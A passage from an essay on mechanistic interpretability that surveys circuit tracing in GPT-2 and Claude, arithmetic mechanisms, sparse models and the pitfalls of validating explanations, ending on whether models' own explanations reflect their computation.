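Larger models needed more neurons per token, but these made up a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number also grew in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim.

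Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect ten-word label, the labels for a single token would run to nearly 2.9 million words. A reader would still have to find out which neurons led to the predicted word and how they affected one another.

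## Whether a whole prediction can be traced

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to follow the connections in a language model from the prompt to the predicted word. It studies GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. After the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John", and the paper identifies the heads responsible.

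### How GPT-2 small picks a name

A simple way to do this task is to list the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), cross out the one that occurs twice, and say the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found groups of heads that together do roughly this:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" or to the word after it, and signal that the name is a repeat.
2. At the final "to", four inhibition heads pick up this signal and keep later heads from attending to "John".
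3. Three name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. To test whether a head matters to some later part of the model, they replaced only what that part receives from the head, using what the head produces when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If Mary's lead over John shrank, the connection mattered. This also revealed that the inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself, which the model's answers don't show.

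The full circuit has 26 heads. Two of them lower the right name's score, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. In the intact model, the right name's score is on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, or odds of about 35 to 1. When the researchers fixed every head outside the circuit at its average output, the difference was 3.10 (87% of the original), or odds of about 22 to 1.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to work out how to make the model fail. If the model picks out "John" because that name is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. They added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

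The circuit left much of the prediction unexplained. When the researchers switched off all three name movers, Mary's lead shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The circuit also failed the hardest test they set for it. They didn't trace what the neuron layers contribute, although the model can't do the task if all the neuron layers after the first are removed.

The circuit explains why the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", but not why it predicts a name at all. The average probability of "Mary" is only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small completes about 80% of such prompts correctly. It probably fails on the rest because other words are sometimes more likely than both names.

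Even a familiar circuit is easy to misdescribe. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes GPT-5's description of this one, in which the inhibition heads lower John's score at the output. Wang and colleagues found that these heads instead steer the name movers' attention away from "John". GPT-5's description gets this step wrong, even though it predicts the same answer.

### How an attribution graph is made

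Wang and colleagues studied one kind of sentence in a small model. Anthropic's researchers wanted a method that could start from any prompt, and they applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced a particular output and how they affected one another.

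The first step is to build a replacement model, in which more readable features stand in for the neurons. These come from a cross-layer transcoder. Like an ordinary transcoder, it learns to imitate the output of the neuron layers, but each feature can write to its own layer and to all later ones. If a_k lists the strengths of the features at layer k, the imitation of layer ℓ's neurons is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k,

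where the matrix D_{k→ℓ} contains what each feature of layer k writes at layer ℓ. This makes the graph shorter. With ordinary transcoders, a prompt that mentioned Copenhagen produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. But if the real model does pass the information along step by step, the shorter graph hides this.

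The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. It doesn't imitate the neurons perfectly. For a smaller test model with 18 layers, the best replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in only half of the test prompts. (The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy.)

So the researchers add error terms, which make up the difference between the replacement model and the original on the prompt they are studying. With these terms, the two models produce exactly the same output. But nobody can interpret the error terms, and the graph doesn't show what caused them.

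The researchers also freeze the attention. They record how much each head attended to each token when the original model processed the prompt, and treat these weights as constants. They do the same with the factors that rescale the vectors between layers. The direct effects on a feature then simply add up. If a_s is the strength of source s and w_st is the weight of its connection to feature t, the total input to t is

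h_t = Σ_s a_s w_st,

where the sources include earlier features, the tokens of the prompt and the error terms. Suppose a feature's input is 5, of which 3 comes from a "Texas" feature, 1.5 from a "capital" feature and 0.5 from an error term. A tenth of its input is then unexplained.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so a program removes the parts with little influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the features and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. Making a graph small enough to fit on a page therefore loses some of the explanation. For a prompt that asked for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that no influence came from error terms or deleted parts. The score fell to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27.

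Researchers then label the features by hand and group those that play the same role on this prompt. For example, three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts can form one group if only the word's first letter matters. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. Finally, researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the other groups and the output change as expected from the graph.

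### 36 + 59

Claude's graph for "36+59=" contains two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding such numbers, which activates one for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for sums ending in 5.

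Together the paths determine the answer. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

It may seem odd that the model has a feature for "6 plus 9" instead of going straight to "ends in 5". Ameisen and colleagues explain why it can't. A feature adds up separate contributions f(a) and g(b) from the two numbers, and is active if the total is positive. A feature that detected a sum of 5 directly would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. But

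[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)].

If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too. The model therefore needs an intermediate step. Features for particular pairs of digits provide that step, like entries in an addition table.

Suppressing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, as the graph predicted. The answer changed to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph was therefore better at predicting which path would be affected than which wrong answer would result.

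Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active in texts that contain no sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to predict the year. The journal's volume number is the number of years since 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature does part of an addition and isn't just a memory of one sum. How Claude recognises that a citation requires addition is still unknown.

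The researchers also asked Claude how it got 95. It said that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. People learn this method at school, but it does not appear in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts, but learned to do them through a separate process that gave it no knowledge of its own method.

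### A rhyme chosen in advance

In another case, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the second line.

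Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Claude write a line that ended in "habit". The same kind of change had no effect at any other token. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable, so part of the explanation for "like" is a word that came about three tokens later.

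The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, perhaps because Claude does not always plan or because the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own rough judgement, and the prompts weren't a random sample of what people ask Claude. The published cases come from the successful quarter. Even in those cases, the researchers say they describe only a small fraction of what the model does, and they call its complexity their most consistent finding.

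Some failures come from freezing the attention patterns. Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but it can't show that a head attended to that name because the name came after "Aunt". That step is the interesting part, and researchers had understood it in smaller models for years. When Claude answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph shows that it picked the option it had internally marked as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as correct.

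A full account of a prediction needs to explain both what the neurons do and why the attention heads attend where they do. Wang and colleagues explained much of what the heads in their GPT-2 circuit attend to but left out the neurons. Attribution graphs explain a replacement for the neurons, without accounting for the heads' choice of where to attend.

Error terms can also hide the whole cause of a prediction. Claude refused a request for malware that was spelled in a garbled way, but nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, so when the model answers a question because something has switched off a "can't answer" feature, that feature is missing from the graph.

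An account of one prompt may or may not hold for the next. Claude used very similar circuits to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. But when Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them. A person can group the relevant features by hand for each prompt, but this makes it hard to tell whether the mechanism is the same.

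Since May 2025, researchers outside Anthropic have been able to make these graphs for popular open-weights models, using tools described in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025). The announcement says the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

### Rules of thumb or trigonometry?

Two other groups have studied how language models do arithmetic, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concludes that models use a "bag of heuristics". *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) concludes that they use a version of the Clock method that Nanda and colleagues proposed for the modular-addition network. Both groups studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and closely related versions of Llama, so the choice of models can't explain the difference.

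Nikankin and colleagues looked for the neurons that matter most when a model completes a prompt like "226 − 68 =". About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to do the task well. Many responded to patterns that a person can describe. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made the numbers in that range more probable. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the result had a particular remainder. Each neuron makes many answers slightly more probable, and the model answers 158 because many neurons raise its probability.

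A program could match 91% of the top neurons to at least one type of rule. A match required only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activate the neuron most and those that the rule predicts, so some labels are quite loose. However, the labels did predict the effect of removing neurons. Removing all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy more on prompts where the rule applied than on prompts where it didn't. Where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

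Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers. They found that the vector for a number a is close to a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first term puts the numbers along a line, and each pair of waves puts them around a circle. With a single circle, the numbers would form a helix, like the steps of a spiral staircase. To test this, the researchers took a prompt with a different first number and replaced that number's vector with the right number's point on the fitted helix. In GPT-J, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 points for the right number's real vector. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09 points.

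In the sum 36 + 59, the circle with T = 10 has 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, the same direction as 180 degrees, which is the position of numbers that end in 5. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

The model needs both kinds of circle, just as the modular-addition network needs several frequencies. The numbers 94 and 96 are each only 3.6 degrees from 95 on the circle with T = 100, but 36 degrees from it on the circle with T = 10 and opposite it on the circle with T = 2.

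In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 bring the two numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19–27 turn it into an answer. When the researchers replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance with the real values. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers' helices into the helix for the sum. Later work corrected the account of the same step in the modular-addition network, so the name "Clock" describes the method's inputs and outputs better than the mechanism between them.

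The two accounts may largely describe the same neurons. A neuron that is active when the sum ends in 5 fits both one of Nikankin's rules and a wave with a period of 10. Ameisen and colleagues similarly say that Claude's last-digit and rough-size features resemble precise and imprecise versions of the circular method. But Claude also has features for sums that begin with certain digits, such as 95, which the waves don't describe. The helix also did worse than a more general description of the vectors when the task was to multiply by 1.5 or to divide and round down.

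*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds wave patterns in the number representations of very different language models, but only some of those models represent numbers in a way that makes their remainders easy to read off. Models trained from scratch on addition problems in which each number is a single token could use several strategies, and their representations depended on the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. So finding wave patterns in a model isn't enough to tell how it adds.

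### Can many small rules explain an answer?

The bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe is closer to an algorithm than their contrast between the two suggests. The rules "near 92" and "ends in 5" are both crude, but combining such rules works for any sum, because exactly one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5. This short argument explains why the model can add pairs it never saw in training. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the rules also build on one another, and call the result a "graph of heuristics" rather than a bag.

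If this argument is right and the size estimate is sometimes too vague to rule out 85 and 105, errors of exactly 10 should be more common than errors of 3. Researchers can check this without looking inside the network.

The account by Nikankin and colleagues is weakest at explaining mistakes. The prompts Llama3-8B got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, contrary to their suspicion that the model fails when too few rules apply to a prompt. On the prompts it got wrong, the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly lower. Predicting a particular mistake therefore requires adding up the neurons' actual contributions, which is close to running that part of the model.

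For arithmetic, I think the rules explain why the model is usually right, but they don't yet explain why it gets a particular sum wrong. Wolfram could reasonably say that such an error has no short explanation. Ordinary text is harder to explain than arithmetic, because nobody has an argument like the one about ten consecutive numbers to show why a thousand small preferences should add up to the right word.

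### Networks that are easier to trace

Researchers can train a network whose connections are easier to follow, instead of untangling an existing one. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

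One task was to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. In the circuit the researchers found, one neuron responds to quotation marks of either kind, and a second has a positive value for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it makes the matching mark more probable. The model could still do the task with only this circuit intact, and failed when they removed the circuit's few connections.

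Tracing circuits in a sparse model, where most weights are zero, has come about as close as anything to a complete narrative explanation of a language model's predictions, since it covers both attention and neurons. Across a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The main drawback is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. The researchers also couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

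The experiment bears on Wolfram's trade-off between power and understandability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits easier to read and the predictions worse. But larger sparse models did better on both counts, so the trade-off isn't fixed. A sparse model doesn't explain the models people already use, but Gao and colleagues reported early results from trying to help explain an ordinary model by linking a sparse one to it.

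Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and others have tried to split up the weights of an existing network instead. In their 2025 method, stochastic parameter decomposition, each weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

Each piece looks for one direction, v_c, in its input and writes one direction, u_c, to its output. For every input, a second network estimates how much each piece matters, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. The method then weakens the pieces at random:

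W′ = Σ_c [g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c] u_c v_cᵀ,

where each r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g_c = 1 stays as it is, while one with g_c = 0 can shrink to any fraction of its size. Training requires the output to stay the same anyway, and at the same time pushes the values of g_c towards zero. The result should be a short list of the pieces that the network needs for a given input.

For a toy network that stores five features in two numbers, the method should find five pieces, one for each feature, even though the features overlap. Because the pieces have to add up to the network's real weights, almost nothing should be left over for an error term. In principle, the method can also apply to attention.

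The evidence in 2025 came from toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. The method recovered those mechanisms. It also needed less computation and was less sensitive to its settings than the version Braun and colleagues had published a few months earlier. In a language model, people would also have to find out what each piece does, so they would still have to label and group the pieces.

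### Larger models in 2026

No study from 2026 seems to have explained every step of even one prediction by a large model. Tigges and colleagues describe individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly large model, but don't combine these descriptions into an account of a whole answer.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) follows a single mechanism further, examining how Llama reasons about things that repeat in a cycle, such as the months of the year. Llama seems to use ordinary addition rather than moving around a circle of twelve months. To find the month six months after August, it would compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February, instead of going halfway round the circle.

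The evidence comes from probes trained only on addition problems. The researchers applied these probes to the cyclic tasks and found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers but not months. When they changed the activations so that these circles encoded a different number, Llama's answers changed to match. Because the probes were not trained on the cyclic tasks, they are unlikely to have picked up an accidental pattern in them. Only a few neurons did the addition, and they fell into groups by period.

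This is good evidence that one mechanism serves many kinds of question, and it makes it more plausible that a short explanation could cover a whole family of answers. The steering experiment doesn't show how Llama recognises that a question about months calls for addition. Lindsey and colleagues also couldn't explain how Claude recognises this for the journal citation.

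## How to tell a true account from a plausible one

Nobody knows the correct account of how Claude or Llama adds numbers, so researchers can't check their own accounts against it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by studying a machine that engineers already understood. They used standard neuroscience methods to analyse the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I.

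### Neuroscience on a games console

The chip has 3,510 transistors. Using a simulator, the researchers could see the state of every transistor while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall, and they could change anything they liked. Someone with a language model's weights is in much the same position.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first reports what happened when individual transistors were disabled in a simulated chip running three video games. For 1,565 of the transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, but they belong to simple components such as adders, which aren't specific to any game, so it would be wrong to call them "Donkey Kong transistors".

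The researchers also looked at when individual transistors switch on. A few seemed strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they were known to have no direct connection with it. The pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game. A label based on this pattern could have predicted a transistor's activity and still been wrong about its job.

Other methods were partly right. One used recordings to infer which regions of the chip influence each other. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, affect the accumulator, which collects results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it found a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Another method split the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, some of which closely matched the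 chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory.

None of this revealed the cycle that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. Jonas and Kording think that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Language model researchers can come closer to this by writing prompts that isolate one task. The study also gives a reason not to conclude from a failed search that there is nothing to find, since the 6502 has a clear explanation and these methods missed it.

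### Similar scores from random weights

When there is no known answer to check against, researchers can still test whether a method finds the same things in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but kept the trained lookup tables for tokens in some copies. They also tested the models with their weights from before training. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token.

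They trained autoencoders on all these versions and sampled 100 features from each. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described each feature, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens were the ones that activate it. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The control with new vectors scored near chance.

This makes sense because a random network still turns "bridge" into a similar vector each time. An autoencoder can find a feature for that vector, and "the word bridge" describes it accurately. Random layers may also preserve or strengthen structure already in the text, but Heap and colleagues leave open how much this contributes.

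They did find a measure that separates the networks. Let p_t be the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t. The entropy

−Σ p_t log₂ p_t

is zero for a feature that is active only on "bridge", and four bits for one that divides its activation equally among 16 tokens. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

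We can learn little about learned computation from an average label score unless we also know the score for a random network. Autoencoders may still find more in a trained model than in a random one, which Heap and colleagues don't dispute. Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is hard to explain as a single-token feature because it responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it.

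### Interventions that open a new route

Changing an activation and watching the output looks like a better test than labelling, because it shows that the activation can affect what the network does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three internal numbers:

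h = (x, 0, x),  y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so the input affects the output only through h₃. Suppose a researcher suspects that the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) carries the input. To test this, they run the network on 1 and on 5, and replace the first run's component along v with the second run's. This changes the first run's internal numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

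The direction v doesn't include h₃, although the suspicion seems right. The edit works because h₁ differs between the two runs and h₂ could affect the output if it changed. Moving along v adds the difference in h₁ to h₂, which then affects the output through a path the network never uses on its own.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in how GPT-2 small picks a name. They trained a direction in the neurons of layer 8 to carry information about which name came first, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes little. They trained another direction in the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the percentage by which each swap reduced the right name's lead. A value above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

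| What they swapped | Neurons of layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| all activations | −8% | 124% |
| one trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| the direction without the part that the next step ignores | 14% | 128% |

In the neuron layer, swapping one direction had a large effect, but swapping the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly helped the model get the right name. We would expect this if the direction works like v in the small network. Many such directions could exist, because at least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on anything later. In the residual stream, by contrast, all three swaps had similar effects. The state swap on the Dallas prompt also edited the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think the problem is less likely.

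Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think such directions are facts about how networks represent things. They also show that in the copying network, the true direction, h₃, fails the test in the table's last row. Removing the part of h₃ that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along that direction gives 1.8 instead of 5.

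That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction to length 1. With rescaling, h₃ passes the test and gives 5, but so does the misleading direction. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and does better than the true one. Either way, the test can't identify the right direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, because rotating the coordinates of h makes v take the role of h₃. They think it is real in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

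The two groups also read the 47% differently. Wu and colleagues think the swap failed to find anything relevant, because it made GPT-2 prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share a job, so a swap in one of them that halves the right name's lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer. For a typical prompt, the odds in favour of the right name would fall from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. But neither group thinks GPT-2 normally keeps the order of the names in these neurons.

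The dispute matters for claims about where a model stores facts. Vilas and colleagues cite a study in which finding the layers that carry a fact didn't help researchers edit it. Makelov and colleagues' explanation is that an edit can change a model's answer by opening an unused route through a layer that never stored the fact. However, they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this training may only produce a direction that returns one answer, and recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

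### Turning an account into a test

An intervention on one direction tests only one step of an account. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test the whole account at once. A researcher states which activations could change without affecting the behaviour. A program then replaces them with activations from other inputs and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

Suppose that, after some layer, a model uses the vector for "Dallas" only to identify the state. Replacing that vector with the one for "Houston" should then leave the answer "Austin" unchanged. If the prediction gets worse, the model also uses something else in the vector. Redwood Research used this kind of test to refine accounts of how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another model checks whether parentheses balance.

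A common way to score the result is

(L_all − L_test) / (L_all − L_model),

where L_model is the model's normal loss, L_all the loss when the program replaces everything, and L_test the loss when it replaces only what the account allows. A high score isn't enough, though. The claim that every activation matters allows no replacements at all, so it scores 100% and explains nothing.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) sets three statistical tests for a proposed circuit:

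1. The circuit alone should outperform the full model as often as the full model outperforms it.
2. When researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what is left should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
3. Removing any single connection from the circuit should make a significant difference.

The third test needs a correction for the number of connections. Without one, about five out of 100 connections that do nothing would look necessary at the usual 5% threshold.

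The researchers applied the tests to six published circuits, and a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed the third test. For two circuits, removing 20% of the connections barely changed how well they matched the model. An account that gave every connection in those two circuits a role would therefore have explained parts the model hardly needs.

Such tests apply only to accounts that somebody has proposed. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the real structure. Several accounts may also pass the tests.

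### Over 45,000 readings of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and three colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways. It could check whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then output true if only the first check passes. Or it could check whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, then output true if either check passes. When both inputs are true, both checks pass in the first method and both fail in the second.

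An exhaustive search found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were 536 ways to read each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations, for a total of 45,543 readings.

A neuron can have several readings because someone has to decide which activations count as "true". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is true, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as true, and AND if the threshold is 1.5. Checking the next neuron rules out some of these readings, but many remain.

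The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. To test a match, they swapped activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

As the researchers increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings per network grew from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer readings, but adding gates beyond four did not clearly reduce the number further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

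### Which of these accounts conflict?

Two accounts of the same network can both be true when one only adds detail to the other. For example, "it finds the state, then the capital" is compatible with a list of the features and heads that do so. Accounts of two different networks don't conflict either. Researchers once attributed the Clock and the Pizza to different modular-addition networks, and each could have been the right account of its own network.

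Méloux and colleagues use a stronger definition, calling two accounts incompatible if both are meant to explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different neurons.

I suspect this definition counts some accounts as rivals when both could be true. A network might contain two routes to the same answer, as Claude seems to for the Dallas prompt. The neuron that can be read as either OR or AND is better described as counting its true inputs. But it's unlikely that all 45,543 readings can be reconciled in these ways.

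One reply is to make the criteria stricter. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) aim for an intelligible algorithm that faithfully simplifies the network's known details. Méloux and colleagues think this approach could help if researchers had to account for all of the network's states and justify whatever they leave out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has one ideal explanation, and that a faithful account has to match the network's activations at every layer as well as its output. This rules out many accounts that get only the output right. But a logic gate produces "true" or "false" rather than an activation, so someone still has to choose how to translate between them, and many of the XOR readings came from this choice.

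Another reply is to require each account to make predictions about new inputs. This helps little with XOR, which has only four possible inputs apart from noise. A language model has a practically unlimited number of possible inputs, and two accounts that agree on a hundred prompts may disagree on the next one. The XOR results may therefore exaggerate the problem for language models, though Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who believes this to demonstrate it.

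Simplicity is of limited help in choosing between explanations. In the experiments it didn't single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that an account should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than a completely different one. Fruitfulness, the ability to predict later observations, seems more useful.

Scientists often accept more than one valid theory. For example, physicists can describe a pendulum with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics and get the same predictions. This gives only limited support to the pragmatic view, on which any account that predicts and controls the network is good enough. Physicists can derive one of these theories from the other, whereas two accounts of the XOR network may disagree about which neurons can be removed safely. People who want to edit the network need to know which account is right.

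### A checklist with an invented example

Suppose a company's model drafts replies to customers and often begins them with "Sorry". A researcher finds a direction in one layer's activations and proposes that the model detects the customer's anger there and apologises because of it. The researcher could check this account as follows (the numbers are invented).

1. Name a rival account and say what would count against the first one. The rival here is that the model apologises when a customer wants a refund. If it apologises just as often to calm customers, the anger account is in trouble.

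2. Repeat the search on a copy with random weights. The label "angry customer" scores 0.86 on the real model, and the best label on the copy scores 0.83. The label's score is therefore hardly evidence that the model has learned anything about anger.

3. Compare the direction with the whole layer. Giving an angry letter the direction's value from a calm letter lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 80% to 45%, but swapping the whole layer leaves it at 79%. The direction probably opens an unused route. The researcher therefore tries the residual stream, where swapping one direction lowers the probability to 20% and swapping everything lowers it to 15%. Random directions leave it near 80%.

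4. Replace whatever the account calls irrelevant. The model's loss is normally 0.4, and it rises to 0.9 when the researcher replaces everything. Here it rises to 0.5, which gives a score of (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 80%. The account is missing something that affects the other 20%.

5. Find cases where the rivals disagree. The researcher writes 50 furious letters that don't ask for a refund and 50 polite ones that do. The model apologises in 12 replies to the first group and 44 to the second, and the direction is mostly active on the second. It seems to represent refund requests. In the original letters, angry customers usually wanted their money back, so the intervention worked even though the label was wrong.

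6. Test the corrected account on letters that played no part in finding it. It holds up on new English letters, but on Spanish ones the direction has almost no effect. The researcher can now claim that a request for a refund causes the apology in English letters, but still has to find out how the model recognises the request.

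## Whether models can explain themselves

The researcher in this example could also have asked the model why it apologised. Chat models answer such questions, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. If these answers and written reasoning described what the model computes, much of the work on activations would be unnecessary.

### Explanations before and after the answer

An explanation written after an answer can't have caused that answer. When someone asks a model why it said "Austin", the model runs new forward passes to predict a suitable reply. That reply could be "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" even if the model used a shortcut, because people explain the answer that way. Claude's mistaken account of its own addition probably arose in the same way.

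A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, since each token depends on the text before it. But the model may have computed an answer while processing the question and then written steps that lead to it. Something missing from the steps may also have determined the answer.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model's account of its own output never explains the mechanism that produced it. To do so, the account would have to draw on the training data, parameters or activations involved. Instead, it is just the result of more next-token prediction, and it can't reflect the earlier computation if the model has no access to information about it. According to Sarkar, asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may change the answer, but it still doesn't ground the explanation in the mechanism.

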